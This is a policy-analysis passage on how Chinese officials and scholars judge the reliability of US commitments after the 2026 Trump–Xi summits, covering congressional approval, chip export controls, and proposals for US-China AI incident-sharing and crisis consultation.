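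In the DigiChina forum *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), the sociologist Junmin Wang discusses the new boards of trade and investment. Regular negotiations meant to avoid "surprise attacks", Wang writes, "may not necessarily enhance trust or guarantee reliability", though they could stop either side from arbitrarily destroying the truce. Wang teaches at the University of Memphis, so this is an American academic's view, not evidence of official Chinese thinking, but it does match Jia's complaint about sudden measures from US agencies.

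Chinese assessments of the Washington summit put more weight on the two leaders. In Xinhua's *为中美探索大国相处之道提供明确战略指引* (2026), Chen Wenxin, of a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, called the leaders' diplomacy the anchor of the relationship. Yuan Zheng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said there that the new relationship had to consist of action, not slogans.

In *郑永年：元首成功会晤之后，把中美共识做大做深做强* (2026), the political scientist Zheng Yongnian says that Trump and Xi now agree first, and then their departments carry out what they agreed. Under earlier presidents, he says, officials and think tanks designed much of US policy and the president was closer to a "rubber stamp". Zheng sees Trump's approach as an advantage for diplomacy. It also means that more depends on one person.

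Media commentary has been less consistent. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the Washington summit, the columnist Chen Xia predicted "toothless" clauses on AI risk and called Trump's approach a tactic for the midterms. Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by People's Daily, argued in July that Washington had given up on defeating China quickly and was trying to prolong its lead.

By the Shenzhen summit in November, state media were more positive. *Observations at a historic APEC* (2026), a Beijing Review column by Danny Haiphong, presents Xi's decision to meet Trump at the airport as a return of Trump's gesture in September, when he met Xi's plane. In *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Shen and Wang, 2026), Chinese observers say relations could keep improving if both sides respect equality and mutual benefit. But *Trump, Xi signal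 closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the practical disputes that remained, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw new US curbs on AI chips as a test of the truce.

### Would a vote in Congress change China's view?

In most of this commentary, the president makes US promises and Congress might spoil them. Tsinghua University's notice of a paper on the new framework, *Da Wei discusses the constructive strategic stability* (2026), stresses that Trump agreed to the framework and that the White House formally confirmed it. Jia worries about Congress, but he proposes crisis mechanisms and an unofficial channel between people close to the leaders, and does not propose a vote on agreements. Another Chinese commentator, whose views are summarised in *The new framework does not mean risks are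 gone*, expects renewed turbulence if Congress passes more laws on China.

This evidence can also support the opposite conclusion, since analysts who fear that Congress will wreck a president's policy have a reason to value an agreement Congress has approved. But none of them appears to draw that conclusion or to compare promises made with and without congressional approval. They were mostly writing about a general framework for relations, which needs no statute, so they had little reason to consider the question.

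China's conduct in an earlier trade case provides better evidence. Before China joined the World Trade Organization, its normal tariff treatment in the United States came up for renewal every year, and Congress could try to block it. In a 1999 deal on China's entry, the Clinton administration promised to seek permanent normal treatment, and in 2000 Congress passed a law providing for it. Beijing clearly valued a vote that ended the yearly uncertainty. But Trump was still able to impose heavy tariffs in 2018 under other statutes, so Chinese officials have also seen that an act of Congress can give little protection.

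A compute cap would need a statute, as in the 1999 case but unlike the new framework. Chinese negotiators would therefore probably want Congress to vote on it, whatever their colleagues say about leader diplomacy. They might still doubt that the vote would protect China from new sanctions or chip controls.

### How much is bargaining or propaganda?

Chinese officials have an interest in calling the United States unreliable, because the accusation helps them justify retaliation and demand that Washington make the first concession. The white papers of 2019 and 2025 both appeared while the two countries were raising tariffs on each other. Favorable statements can also be strategic. Hass (2026), in *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump*, argues that Beijing keeps Trump personally involved because it thinks this makes a sudden reversal less likely. If so, public statements about the importance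 of the two leaders are partly meant to keep him involved.

Scholars' work deserves more weight when it includes points that do not help Beijing. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, writing in the American magazine Foreign Policy, criticises new US restrictions but also faults China for not setting out a clear agenda for the AI talks (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Jia published his article in Chinese first, so he was not writing mainly to persuade Americans. Even so, scholars in China have little freedom to argue publicly that their government breaks its promises.

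China's handling of chip purchases may reveal more about its trust in the United States than its officials' statements do. In 2026 the United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, with up to 75,000 chips for each, according to reports cited by the Fudan researchers. China held up the purchases for months and by September had allowed only limited orders. The researchers explain that Beijing is unlikely to build critical computing systems on foreign supplies it considers unstable or insecure. The restrictions are more convincing than a complaint because they deprive Chinese companies of chips they want. But China also wants to protect its own chipmakers, so the restrictions aren't evidence of distrust alone.

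### American doubts about China

Americans have similar complaints about China. The Peterson Institute estimates that China bought less than 60 per cent of the US exports it had promised to buy in 2020 and 2021 under the Phase One deal. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, and Beijing maintains that it kept its side of the deal. Hass reports that US officials said in 2026 that China was "only partly meeting its obligations" on rare earths, which its government fully controls, but he also notes real progress against fentanyl. After the Beijing summit, Harding (2026) concluded in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* that the value of its results would depend on the details and on implementation, which is close to what Chinese scholars say about Washington.

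### What would make a US commitment on AI credible

Chinese proposals mostly concern conduct. Xiao wants Washington to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a round of AI talks. To do this, the US government would have to stop its own departments from announcing restrictions in that period. She also suggests starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, then adding a technical working group that meets regularly.

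In a Tsinghua report, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), Qi Haotian of Peking University proposes a narrow channel for China and the United States to share information about AI incidents. Officials would use it to check whether a dangerous AI anomaly was real, how far it had spread and whether someone had disguised it, but not to settle blame or resolve a crisis. Each side would quickly fill in a short template giving the time of the event, the sectors affected, its confidence about the cause and the steps taken to contain it. China could then judge whether the United States was keeping its promise by how promptly its forms arrived and how accurate they were.

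In the same report, Dong Ting of Tsinghua suggests that when AI-generated content causes a serious dispute, the two governments should consult for a few hours before they respond. Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants more countries to join the 2024 understanding on human control of nuclear weapons, so that it gradually becomes a more binding multilateral rule. Sun's proposal comes closest to a demand for a firmer legal form, but it relies on other nuclear powers and the United Nations rather than Congress.

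Zheng adds that companies must also agree, because they build and run the technology and many arrangements would fail without them. The Fudan researchers expect gradual talks on particular chip restrictions and doubt that China will accept conditional licences in place of fair market access. Fair access would be the hardest of these conditions for Washington to meet, and the chip bills in the defence package would make it harder to offer.
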